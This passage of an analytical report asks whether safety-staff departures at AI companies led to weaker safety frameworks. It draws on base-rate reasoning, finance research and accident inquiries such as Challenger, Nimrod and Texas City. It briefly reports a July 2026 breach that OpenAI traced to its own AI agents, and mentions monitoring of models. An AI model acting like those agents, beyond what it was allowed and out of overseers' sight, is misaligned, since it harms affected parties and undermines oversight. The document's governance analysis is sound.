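| OpenAI, same period | 11 (wide) | 61% | 85% |
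| Anthropic, September 2023 to September 2026 (36 months) | 2 (narrow) | 15% | 28% |
| Anthropic, same period | 7 (wide) | 44% | 69% |

These figures show how strongly a departure's timing suggests that it weakened a policy. Suppose that, before looking at any dates, someone gives a 25 percent chance that turnover weakened OpenAI's version 2. Suppose also that a causal link would always put a departure in the six months before the release. Finding one there multiplies the odds by 1/0.70, or about 1.4, and raises the probability only to 32 percent. The same reasoning with Anthropic's narrow count and a three-month window multiplies the odds by 6.5 and gives 68 percent. A departure just before a revision is much stronger evidence at a company where few people leave. It would have been strong evidence against Anthropic in February 2026 if the drafting dates had not already explained it.

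The formula overestimates the chance that a random date falls within six months after a departure when departures cluster, as they tend to. A reorganization moves several people at once, and colleagues follow each other out. Four of the eleven changes in OpenAI's wide count fell between May and November 2024, and five more between May and October 2026. Clusters leave longer gaps between them, so fewer dates fall soon after a change. A direct count avoids this error by dividing the number of days that fall within six months after a change by the total number of days in the period. For the narrow OpenAI count, this gives about 60 percent, compared with 70 from the formula. With a three-month window the difference is negligible, at 43 percent against 45.

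Counting clustered revisions separately can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Anthropic has published eight revisions of the RSP since the first version, and six came out within six months after the change of officer or Sharma's resignation. If each revision independently had a 28 percent chance of falling within those periods, six or more of the eight would do so less than once in a hundred times. But five of the six are versions 3.0 to 3.4, which all follow the same resignation. Counting those five as a single episode leaves two cases out of four, and a result at least that high would occur by chance about one time in three.

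Whoever does the calculation should choose the window and the list of people before looking at the revision dates, because otherwise they could widen the window until it contains a departure.

### Step 3: Look for cases that break the pattern

The easiest test is to compare departures before and after a revision. If a company weakens its rules because someone who defended them has left, departures should cluster before the release. If staff leave because they object to the new rules, some departures should come after the release, once people have read them. Scandinaro and Sharma left Anthropic in the six months before version 3.0 of the RSP. In the six months after, Clark changed jobs and Cuéllar left the Trust, so a broad count is even. For version 2 of OpenAI's framework, more of the changes came before the release: Brundage and Weng left in the six months before it, and at most one relevant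 person moved in the six months after. But Brundage had no role in the framework, and such small numbers are weak evidence.

The sample should also include revisions that tightened the rules. Anthropic's version 3.2, which gave the Trust more power, came out less than three months after Sharma resigned. Meta published what looks like a stricter framework after rebuilding its whole AI organization. Starting from a list of broken promises and looking for earlier departures would exclude these cases and produce a perfect correlation simply because of how the sample was chosen.

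Some companies weakened provisions when nobody relevant had left. Between February and August 2025, xAI softened its promise to call the police, months before its known safety departures. Anthropic narrowed its protection against insiders in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, under the same Responsible Scaling Officer as for version 2.1. Companies can evidently weaken commitments without losing people, which makes it harder to attribute the change to departures in cases where people did leave.

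Comparing safety departures with executive turnover elsewhere in the company can help detect a shared cause. In September 2024, OpenAI's chief technology officer Mira Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew and research vice president Barret Zoph announced on the same day that they were leaving. Madry had moved two months earlier, and Brundage left a month later. If executives were leaving throughout the company, the safety exits may have had more to do with money, exhaustion or Altman's management than with the framework. The comparison should use rates, because larger departments tend to lose more people. Evidence of a link to the framework would be stronger if safety staff left at an unusually high rate while other departments were stable.

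### Step 4: Look for one person's influence on one provision

If a company weakened a provision because the person defending it had left, there may be a memo or public post from before the change in which that person argued for the provision, or a colleague may remember them doing so. If a successor proposed the change, a drafter may say so, or the successor may have criticized the provision before taking the job. If a dispute over the provision drove someone out, they might mention it in their resignation letter. General unhappiness with the company fits all three explanations, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

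Which provisions were weakened can also help identify the cause. If a departure was the cause, the provisions that person defended should weaken and most others should stay the same. If competitive pressure was the cause, the most expensive provisions should weaken, regardless of who was responsible for them. Sharma's case doesn't fit the first pattern. Anthropic kept its promise of strong filters, the area he had led, and dropped promises about pausing and about defending against state hackers, with which he had no known connection.

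Evidence from a company's internal arguments can outweigh all the evidence from timing. But companies keep these arguments private, so not finding such evidence only slightly lowers the chance that a departure mattered.

### What studies of other companies found

Finance researchers have faced the same problem with far more data. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, asked whether companies get into trouble after outside board members quit, and whether the exits cause the trouble. They followed 2,282 American companies from 1999 to 2010 and identified 7,154 departures by checking which directors were missing from the next year's shareholder documents.

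Most of these exits were routine. A director aged 70 or over was about three times as likely to leave as a younger one, all else being equal, and a change of chief executive in the previous year raised the rate by about a quarter. Fahlenbrach and colleagues therefore built a statistical model of expected departures. They labeled an exit a surprise if the director's predicted chance of staying another year was more than 75 percent, which was true of about 30 percent of exits. They also tried two other definitions, including a cruder one that counted every exit before age 70 as a surprise, and got similar though sometimes weaker results.

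In the year after a surprise exit, companies' shares trailed those of companies with no departures by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a month. The researchers also looked at four kinds of bad event: accounts restated because of irregularities, a shareholder lawsuit for fraud, a badly received acquisition, and an extreme monthly fall in the share price. At least one of these happened in 18.8 percent of company-years. A surprise exit raised the probability by about 3 percentage points, or roughly a sixth. The researchers found no increase after expected exits.

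To test whether losing a director harms a company or directors leave because they expect trouble, the researchers looked at directors who died. These directors did not leave because they saw bad news coming, so if losing a director does harm, companies should also suffer after a death. When the researchers used the 124 deaths in the sample to isolate departures unrelated to the company's prospects, the effects on profits and on the combined measure of bad events were no longer statistically significant. They concluded that directors mostly leave because they expect trouble and want to protect their reputations or avoid the extra work.

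The conclusion is reasonable, but the test is weaker than it may sound. When they used only sudden deaths, the estimated effect on bad events was 3.6 points, about as large as the original association. That estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but this doesn't show that the effect was zero. They did find a marginally significant effect on extreme falls in the share price, and they could not rule out that the exits caused those falls. Their better evidence is that the estimates for restatements and lawsuits were slightly negative.

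For safety frameworks, the study makes it more plausible that a coming change causes people to leave than that their absence causes the change. The comparison is imperfect, though. An outside director sits on several boards and loses little by leaving one, while a safety lead gives up a salary and often a lot of stock. Someone inside the company can also block a policy revision, whereas a director may be unable to stop a lawsuit over past accounts.

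The study also shows why stated reasons are a poor guide to why people leave their posts. In a smaller set of 361 announcements with no other company news around them, only two of the exits classed as surprises under the stricter models cited a disagreement with management. The other directors mostly gave no reason or a personal one, such as too many commitments. Quiñonero Candela's wish to get back to building things may well be his full reason, but an outsider could not tell it from a polite excuse.

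Very few departures from AI companies are as unrelated to safety policy as a death would be. The closest case may be Christiano, who left Anthropic's Trust in April 2024 to join the US government, a move that had nothing to do with the RSP. Six months later, Anthropic widened the RSP's escape clause. But Anthropic only consulted the Trust, and one case can't establish a pattern.

Research on finance chiefs mostly starts from the misconduct and examines what happened to the executives. Hennes, Leone and Miller (2008) separated honest mistakes from deliberate misreporting in *The Importance of Distinguishing Errors from Irregularities in Restatement Research*, and found that chief executives and finance chiefs lost their jobs much more often around the deliberate cases. In those cases, the turnover followed the wrongdoing. Feng, Ge, Luo and colleagues (2011) concluded in *Why Do CFOs Become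 Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?* that finance chiefs took part more because of pressure from powerful chief executives than for profit. Keeping the same officer in place therefore doesn't prove that the rules are safe, particularly where the officer can't outvote the chief executive.

Compliance officers would be the closest comparison to a Responsible Scaling Officer, but their departures are hard to study. American listed companies must promptly report the departure of a director, chief executive or finance chief, but they usually don't have to report a compliance chief's departure unless that person is among their best-paid executives. Outsiders who want to know who signs a Risk Report face a similar lack of disclosure.

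### Why the strongest objectors may leave first

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman offered an explanation for how departures could weaken an organization even if everyone who left could be replaced. He wrote that people unhappy with a declining organization can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Those who care most about quality notice the decline first and, if they have a good alternative, leave first, so the organization loses the people who would have complained most effectively. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which could go on giving poor service because its most demanding customers had switched to trucks.

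Safety researchers at AI companies have had excellent job options elsewhere, including at rival developers, nonprofits and government institutes. The most worried among them may also attract the most offers. If they leave one at a time over several years, each for a different reason, the company may later propose a weaker rule to a staff that is on average less inclined to object. This could happen without anyone planning it, and no single exit would show up as the cause in the tests above. Detecting this effect would require comparing staff opinion over several years, and no company has published such a comparison.

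Hirschman also saw reasons why the most alarmed people might stay. Loyal members stay longer and press for change, and their complaints have more force because they might leave. Leaving also doesn't remove every harm. A customer who switches from trains to trucks no longer suffers from bad rail service, but a researcher who thinks her employer is building something dangerous to everyone will be in the same danger after she resigns. She may decide to stay as long as she has any influence, or to leave and campaign from outside. Korbak, Balesni and Wang were still arguing inside OpenAI when it dismissed them, while Leike and Coxon left and spoke publicly. So the most alarmed people do not always leave first, though the study of directors gives some reason to think that many do.

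Hirschman's argument also means that a departure can be both an effect and a cause. A dispute may drive out an objector, whose absence then makes the next concession easier. It is therefore better to judge each revision separately, and sometimes each provision.

### Anthropic, October 2024: a shared cause

Anthropic published version 2.0 and announced Kaplan as its new Responsible Scaling Officer on the same day. McCandlish held the post until then, so most of the drafting must have taken place during his tenure, and Kaplan's appointment cannot have led to a text that was already finished. There is no evidence that McCandlish lost the post because he objected to the revision. He stayed in the company's leadership, and neither he nor anyone else is known to have mentioned a quarrel.

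A shared cause best explains the change of officer and the policy revision. Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy had found lapses in testing, and the company announced new rules, a new officer and a search for a full-time head at the same time. The expanded job may have been a reason to pick someone else. This explanation is fairly secure for the revision as a whole, but less so for the escape clause, which Anthropic widened in the same version. The lessons of the first year don't explain that change, and Anthropic has not said who proposed it.

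### OpenAI, April 2025: mostly coincidence, with one possible exception

The dates are very weak evidence here that departures led to weaker commitments. By the narrow count, about 60 to 70 percent of randomly chosen dates at OpenAI would fall within six months after a leadership change. OpenAI also called the first framework "a living document" in December 2023, so it planned to revise the text whoever was in charge. Quiñonero Candela probably led the team during the revision, and the public reasons that he, Madry and Weng gave for moving on were unrelated to the framework. No one is known to have defended the persuasion category and then left.

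Competitive pressure is the main alternative explanation. It could account for the automated tests and the clause on competitors, and it could also have worn out safety staff. But the idea that it wore out the three people directly responsible for the framework remains a guess.

OpenAI's promise to test fine-tuned models may have a different history. Steven Adler, one of the company's evaluators, left a few months before it dropped the promise. Fortune quotes his reaction: "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments." The promise belonged to his field, and he evidently valued it. This is the closest the public record comes to a case where a provision was cut after its defender left. But the record doesn't show that he fought for the promise inside the company or had enough standing to save it. A 2024 memo in which he or a colleague objected to dropping the tests would make the case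 much stronger.

### Anthropic, February 2026: coincidence, and an arrival that mattered

As far as outsiders can tell, no departure caused Anthropic to drop its pause commitment. Scandinaro took a better job, and his exit was probably a coincidence. Sharma may have resigned over the policy, but he named no provision in his letter, and someone who objected to ending the pause would have had strong reason to mention it after the announcement. His exit, too, is somewhat more likely to have been a coincidence.

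Unlike the other revisions, this one has direct evidence of how the change came about, because Karnofsky has described joining the company and leading the rewrite. A test based only on departures would have left him out, so the list of leadership changes should also include arrivals and what each newcomer had previously said about the policy.

### OpenAI, August 2026: too early for a verdict on the text

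The Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra prompted OpenAI to rewrite its framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* also reports the company's claim that it was tightening its standards more widely, not only reacting to the breach. Either way, OpenAI would probably have rewritten the document even if Heidecke had stayed.

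The breach can't explain Heidecke's exit, though. Chen's memo about the reorganization was public by July 10. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to July 11 to 13, and the company traced it to its own agents on July 20. The reported breakup of the Preparedness team came later, at the end of July, and Constantin relayed the explanation that OpenAI was streamlining before a stock market listing. The listing could be a shared cause, since a company preparing to sell shares may want both fewer teams and fewer promises. So far, however, OpenAI has not cut back its promises. eWeek reports that Mia Glaese, who took over the safety teams in July, helped present the new safeguards in August and spoke of "requirements and expectations for safe development". She evidently supports them, although presenting a policy is weaker evidence of support than proposing it.

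Coincidence best explains the timing of the July changes and the decision to rewrite the framework. It is still unclear whether departures affected the content, because Robinson and the three dismissed researchers left during the drafting and OpenAI had published no third version by November 18. This gives outsiders an unusual chance to write down now what they would expect to see if those departures weakened the framework, so that nobody can accuse them of choosing the evidence afterwards.

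- Robinson oversaw OpenAI's safety reports. If his absence matters, the rules on what OpenAI must document and publish before a release should become looser.
- Korbak, Balesni and Wang argued against designs that make a model harder to monitor. In November, OpenAI wrote that it evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behavior, both during training and before deployment. If their absence matters, version 3 might leave out that practice or make it optional.
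- None of the four had a known role in protecting model weights from theft. If those rules become looser by just as much, a general pressure on the company is a better explanation than the loss of particular people.

A stricter third version would not prove that the departures were harmless. Christiano joined the board's safety committee in September and Madry returned in October, so OpenAI may have gained defenders of the framework while losing others. An outsider would again have to look at individual provisions and who had worked on them to tell whether these arrivals had offset harm from the departures.

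## Safety departments before accidents in aviation, spaceflight and energy

AI companies have published safety frameworks only since 2023, which is too short a time to show what happens when a company weakens the teams that check its work. Spaceflight, aviation and energy have much longer records. After a major accident, official investigators usually see the kinds of memos, budgets and testimony that AI companies keep private. They can reconstruct how a safety office lost staff or authority, sometimes years before the accident, and judge how much that loss contributed to it.

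### Challenger: fewer checkers for more flights

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, devoted a chapter of its 1986 report to what it called NASA's silent safety program.

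NASA declared the shuttle operational in 1982, after four test flights, and apparently assumed that routine flights would need less checking. The safety, reliability and quality staff then shrank at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, while the number of flights rose. NASA headquarters reorganized its safety offices several times. The commission gave no headcount for Marshall, but it found that the chief engineer at headquarters, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

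The remaining safety staff often reported to the people whose work they checked. Marshall's head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the shuttle's hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to the managers who prepared the shuttle for launch.

In March 1983 NASA also stopped requiring centers such as Marshall to report flight safety problems and trends to the shuttle program's managers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Johnson's director of safety proposed the change, and later explained that he had wanted to streamline the system for the operational phase. The change did not depend on anyone leaving. In that one respect the case resembles Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment, which was proposed by someone who had helped invent such policies.

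Engineers found one damaged O-ring in this type of joint on the first nine flights and damage on more than half of the next sixteen, but nobody analyzed the trend. Marshall's quality director later said that once someone assembled the data, it "just jumps off the page". Marshall had also imposed a launch constraint, a formal finding that a problem was serious enough to justify not launching, on six flights without telling the managers in Houston. On the evening before the launch, Marshall and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, discussed the problem by telephone, and nobody thought to invite a safety representative.

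From 1974 NASA had a Crew Safety Panel, which brought astronauts, engineers and project managers together and met 24 times by the end of 1978. NASA never meant the panel to outlast the test flights, and it effectively stopped functioning in 1980. When its first chairman, Scott Simpkinson, retired in 1981, NASA merged it into another group, which took over neither its members nor its work. His retirement probably ended a function that was already in decline.

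The Rogers Commission traced the Challenger accident to the joint's faulty design, which NASA and Thiokol failed to recognize, then failed to fix, and finally accepted. It was more cautious about the role of the safety staff, finding that cuts to the staff had "adversely affected mission safety" and that the accident "might have been avoided" with a working safety program. In its view, the weakened safety offices missed a chance to catch a danger they had not created.

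### Columbia: a safety office that depended on the program it checked

Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing another seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the shuttle's heat protection. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examined what had happened to the reforms made after the Challenger accident.

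NASA created a safety office at headquarters in July 1986, as the Rogers Commission had recommended, but did not give it the direct authority over safety staff that the commission wanted. The space centers kept their own safety offices, which drew most of their money from the programs they oversaw. In 1990 Congress's auditors concluded that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organization and called for central funding, which NASA never introduced. In 2003 the shuttle program was still buying its safety services from the centers, so the jobs of the staff who checked the program depended on its willingness to pay for them.

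Meanwhile, the shuttle program's budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade, according to *Why The Accident Occurred*, the second part of the board's report. The program's workforce fell from 30,091 people in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002, and the number of NASA employees among them fell from 3,781 to 1,718. These figures cover the whole program, so they show pressure on everyone rather than a cut aimed at safety staff.

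The bigger change for safety came in 1996, when NASA put most shuttle work under a single contract with United Space Alliance. NASA stopped inspecting much of the work directly and instead reviewed the contractor's results. It dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections, and experienced engineers moved to other jobs. The board judged that these changes weakened and complicated a safety system that already had problems.

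At Johnson Space Center, one official came to hold four safety roles for the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters. Before each launch he ran a review for headquarters that was supposed to be independent but covered some of his own work. The program manager, who was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety, had one person on staff for safety.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave organizational causes the same weight as the foam. It blamed years of tight resources, schedule pressure, barriers to communication and a habit of treating past success as proof of safety. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, described the organizational cause more narrowly as "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances". John Logsdon, another member, told PBS that the cuts to money and staff had left the program too little margin.

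The board also thought an organization's culture could outlast reorganizations and the departure of key people, which counts against explaining failures by who left. After Challenger, NASA appointed new directors at its three human spaceflight centers, but by 2003 schedule pressure had returned and safety staff were again silent. If the board was right, a company that replaces a weak safety officer with a strong one may change less than it expects.

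### Nimrod: eight years of cuts and reorganization

A Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review, published in 2009. Of all the accounts in these cases, its chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes in the most detail how a safety function was taken apart.

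Haddon-Cave dated the decline from a 1998 defense review that sought to save money by merging organizations. In April 2000 the Ministry of Defence combined the logistics branches of the army, navy and air force. The new organization's chief, General Sam Cowan, set a goal of cutting the cost of its work by 20 percent in about five years. This came on top of a 3 percent budget cut over three years and assumed efficiency savings of 3 percent a year. Cowan told Haddon-Cave's review that he had picked the 20 percent figure himself and had not assessed the risk of the program as a whole. He defended the goal as an aspiration and said staff would assess the risk of each separate measure. Haddon-Cave rejected this defense because people further down had treated the goal as an order.

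In 2000 the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, who had been responsible for the airworthiness of every fleet and had personally questioned the officers in charge of each type of aircraft. These reviews ended with the post, and full airworthiness audits did not properly resume until late 2005. In April 2002 the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety became part of a joint center for all three services, which had no authority to inspect below headquarters level. Between 1996 and 2003 the RAF lost more than half of its flight safety staff.

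Around 100 project teams now managed military equipment largely on their own. The leader of the Nimrod team, George Baber, had to keep the aircraft flying, save money and keep them safe. In the letter that delegated these duties to him, airworthiness came in the last of 31 paragraphs. Until 2005 his immediate superiors were a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, none of whom had the engineering background to question his judgment.

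Haddon-Cave linked all this to the crash through the Nimrod's safety case, in which Baber's team and its contractors missed the risks that destroyed XV230. Haddon-Cave criticized Baber and others by name, but found that the demand for savings and constant change had distracted them and that too few people were checking their work. He called the organizational failures a significant cause of the loss.

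One of his ten examples does not fit the dates. On April 1, 2005, the ministry removed the senior officer who stood between Baber and the head of logistics, and Baber said he felt "abandoned". But by Haddon-Cave's own account, the team had finished the flawed safety case by the beginning of that year. Removing the officer could have made the flaws harder to discover before the crash, but could not have caused them.

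Critics of the review also dispute its starting point. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a page on a campaign website, claims that the ministry had already cut its airworthiness budget by 28 percent three times in a row from 1991, under a Chief Engineer whom Haddon-Cave praised. The page is a weak and partisan source, and its figures need checking against the ministry's records. If they are right, abolishing the Chief Engineer's post mattered less than Haddon-Cave thought, since a respected holder of the post had not been able to prevent the cuts.

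### The 737 MAX: checkers on the manufacturer's payroll

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the main factors congressional investigators identified, including pressure to produce, faulty assumptions about design, a culture of concealment and "conflicted representation". The last refers to Boeing employees whom the FAA allowed to approve parts of the plane on its behalf while Boeing still paid and managed them.

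The case is therefore evidence about independence more than about staff cuts or reorganizations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) begins its history of the company with a merger and a change of culture. But Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, quotes the investigators' conclusion that no single failure, technical mistake or mismanaged event caused the crashes. According to the committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the investigators blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

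The House report is also less clearly neutral than the other inquiries, because staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that Republicans on the committee called it partisan.

### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon: two accidents at BP

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City on March 23, 2005 killed 15 workers and injured 180. BP had acquired the refinery by merging with Amoco at the end of 1998. The US Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency, reported in 2007 that BP had told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 percent in 1999 and had asked for another 25 percent for 2005, although much of Texas City's equipment was in poor repair. The refinery's training department had shrunk from 28 people to 8. After BP cut a control room post, one operator had to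 watch three units at once. The Board concluded that cost-cutting, lack of investment and pressure to produce had damaged the refinery's process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks.

The refinery had also had many managers in quick succession. Two months before the explosion, consultants from Telos told BP that they had never seen so many leadership changes in so short a time, and that the instability made it very hard to manage safety. No other case here has such a direct written warning about turnover from before the harm occurred.

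BP commissioned a separate panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. In 2007 the panel found that BP had taken declining rates of personal injuries, such as falls and cuts, as a sign that it was controlling the danger of explosions. The panel did not investigate the cause of the Texas City explosion, so its findings describe only BP's safety management.

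Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working on a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers. Shortly before, BP had separated its drilling engineers from the managers who ran the wells. Three days before the explosion, John Guide, who supervised the well from shore, emailed his manager to ask what authority he had, because the separation had left him unsure. The presidential commission on the spill, which reported in January 2011, blamed management failures at BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean, including BP's failure to assess the risks of late changes to its plan for the well. Guide's email is good evidence that the reorganization caused confusion, but it doesn't show that the crew would have read the final pressure test correctly under the old structure.

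### How long the damage takes to show

Most of these accidents came years after the decisions that investigators criticized.

| Change to oversight or management | Accident | Time between | How the inquiry linked the organization to the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA stops requiring safety reports to Houston, March 1983 | Challenger, January 1986 | Almost 3 years | A working safety program might have prevented it |
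| NASA moves shuttle work to one contractor, 1996 | Columbia, February 2003 | 6 to 7 years | The organization mattered as much as the foam |
| Ministry of Defence abolishes the RAF's Chief Engineer, 2000 | Nimrod XV230, September 2006 | About 6 years | Organizational failures were a significant cause |
| BP orders a 25 percent cost cut, 1999 | Texas City, March 2005 | About 6 years | Cuts damaged process safety |
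| BP separates engineering from operations, early 2010 | Deepwater Horizon, April 2010 | Weeks or months | Management failures in general |

The 737 MAX is missing because investigators criticized a standing arrangement and not a change on a particular date.

Because the delays are long, a year without an accident after an AI company reorganizes is little evidence that the reorganization did no harm. But a longer delay also gives other causes more time to contribute. By 2006 the Nimrods were more than 30 years old, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had greatly increased the demands on them. Haddon-Cave counted both among the pressures on Baber's team.

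### What the cases have in common

Several reorganizations divided responsibility for a danger among everyone, so that nobody was fully responsible for it. When the joint center absorbed the RAF's inspectorate, the RAF's own commands cut their flight safety staff too, presumably because they thought the center would do the inspectorate's work, but it did not. By 2005 the center itself described the system of airworthiness rules as confusing and "seemingly dysfunctional". Haddon-Cave wrote that the ministry had in effect "orphaned" the risk. Elon Musk described a similar arrangement when he said that safety at xAI is everyone's job, though xAI has not had an accident on this scale.

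Safety staff also worked for people with deadlines to meet. The Columbia board thought this arrangement could let cost and schedule influence safety decisions unintentionally. It described checkers who either approved the program's analysis or had to argue against people with more information. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive who was also responsible for research, an arrangement that resembles Marshall's reporting line. Anthropic has a different version of the problem, because its Responsible Scaling Officer is also its chief science officer. Baber likewise both led the Nimrod team and was the engineer responsible for the aircraft's safety. Haddon-Cave thought the choice between those roles was too important to leave to the person holding them.

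Each organization except possibly Boeing received specific warnings from inside that nobody with authority acted on in time, though the cases are alike only on this point. In 1998 a team from the RAF's inspectorate reported that the Nimrod fleet had too few people, declining experience and poor morale. Officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". In 1999 an independent team warned NASA that its safety organization was not independent enough and that the desire to cut costs was eroding its ability to manage risk. In 2002 a task force proposed that shuttles should fly only if NASA, the contractor and an independent safety body all agreed. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about unmonitored models months before the Hugging Face breach.

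Departures of safety leaders play a small part in most of these accounts. Budget targets and reorganizations removed posts and changed reporting lines, often while the people who understood the danger were still there. In 2004, when officials discussed abolishing the committee on the airworthiness of fixed-wing aircraft, Baber successfully argued for keeping it. He understood why the committee was needed, but his own team's safety case was faulty.

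### Inquiries that start from an accident

Governments rarely set up commissions when there has been no accident, so this record omits organizations that cut or reorganized their safety staff and had none. Nobody knows how many there are. Even the organizations in the record went years without a disaster. The shuttle flew 87 missions between its return to service in 1988 and the loss of Columbia, with much the same weakness in its safety offices throughout.

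The links look firmer in hindsight than they did at the time. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the pressures on the Nimrod and then said that on September 2, 2006 "the inevitable happened". Yet auditors had praised the Nimrod team's safety management in February 2004, and a second audit in September 2005 found that most of its work met the requirements for safety and airworthiness. Haddon-Cave accepted that Baber's superiors had little reason to suspect a problem. Similarly, NASA's outside safety panel reviewed the new contract in 1996 and found no unacceptable risk.

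Warnings given before an accident are better evidence than investigators' later conclusions, because the people who gave them did not know what would happen. The 1998 report on the Nimrod, the 1999 report on the shuttle and the consultants' report on Texas City were all written before the accidents. But they too come from organizations that later had accidents, and similar warnings may have been forgotten at organizations that avoided accidents by luck.

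A fair test would compare accidents at organizations with and without the suspected weakness. The Columbia board came closest to this when it looked at unmanned rockets. Rockets that the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation had independently checked for the US Air Force failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. This comparison has the advantage of including successful launches. But the Air Force and commercial companies may use different rockets and accept different risks, so independent checking probably explains only part of the gap.

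In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, particularly if they were small. This supports the idea that financial pressure makes companies less safe, and the airlines were not chosen because they had crashed. The study does not show how the airlines organized their safety departments.

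Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) found in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* that workplace injury rates fell substantially and stayed lower after private equity firms bought listed American companies. Such buyouts often bring cuts and new managers, so reorganizing a company evidently does not always make it more dangerous to work in. But the study measured everyday injuries, and BP's mistake at Texas City was to treat a good record on everyday injuries as a sign that it was protected against an explosion.

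## How the reason for a policy provision gets lost

A rule's wording can stay in a safety framework after its purpose is lost, because nobody who remains knows what the rule was meant to prevent. If someone later proposes to cut the rule, nobody will be able to give a good argument for keeping it. NASA lost the work of its Crew Safety Panel in a similar way when it merged the panel into another group.

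### Where an organization keeps its memory

In *Organizational Memory* (1991), the management researchers James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson listed the places where a company stores what it has learned. The list covers people's memories and notes, the company's culture, procedures, roles and office layout, and outsiders such as former staff, regulators and the press. Walsh and Ungson thought that only individuals could fully retain why a decision was made, because colleagues distort the reasons as they pass them on and a procedure preserves only the steps. The table applies a simplified version of their list to a safety framework.

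| Where memory is held | What it can preserve | What turnover removes |
|---|---|---|
| People | The danger behind a provision and the alternatives that drafters rejected | Most of this, unless a successor asks in time |
| Documents | The exact wording, and the reasons if someone wrote them down | Little of the text, but often the knowledge of where drafts and memos are |
| Routines | How staff test a model | Little at first, though newcomers can't tell which steps matter |
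| Roles | Who signs and who must be consulted | The holder's experience and informal influence, while the formal power stays |
| Outside observers | Published versions, and what staff told them | Nothing directly, but they lose their contacts |

In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) compared the experience that ambulance companies in Mississippi lost when crew members left with the skill that remaining staff lost through lack of practice. Turnover had twice the effect, accounting for about two thirds of what the companies forgot.

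Turnover does not always matter so much. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated in 1990 that American shipyards in the Second World War kept only about 75 percent of their production knowledge from one month to the next. Turnover did not explain the loss, perhaps because the yards had divided the work into simple, standard jobs. Peter Thompson later used better records and found that the yards lost knowledge much more slowly. Both studies measured practical skill, which a successor can pick up by doing the job. The reason for a rule may be easier to lose, because a successor can follow the rule without learning why it exists.

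### From a forgotten reason to a dropped rule

Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer and safety adviser at the British company ICI, argued in *Lessons from Disaster* (1993) that organizations have no memory of their own and depend on the memories of people who eventually leave. After an accident, a company tightens a procedure. Years later, a manager looking for savings asks why staff still follow it, nobody can say, and the procedure lapses until a similar accident happens. In one of his examples, ICI told staff after a 1928 explosion to seal off equipment with a solid plate before opening it for repair, because a closed valve can leak. The practice lapsed, and in 1967 three men died in a fire after workers opened a pump without that protection.

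A provision in a safety framework can go through the same steps. The drafters leave, and the text stays without an explanation of its purpose. Their successors guess differently at the purpose, and some find the provision arbitrary or too expensive. The company then cuts it, or staff follow its wording in a way that no longer prevents the danger. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), his post explaining Anthropic's rewrite, warns that people who find a safeguard unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter and ignore its spirit.

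A policy can also keep a rule but drop the reason for it. In the first version of the RSP, Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method, had grown fourfold. It explained that it had designed the tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase away from the dangerous level, so a model that had just passed could not reach that level before the next test.

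In version 2.1, Anthropic kept the fourfold figure in its rule on when to test but did not repeat the calculation behind it. An evaluator who joined in 2025 might propose testing at every eightfold increase to save time, without knowing that under the original design this could let a model cross the threshold between tests. The omission may have done no harm, because version 2.1 also required staff to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold even after foreseeable improvements.

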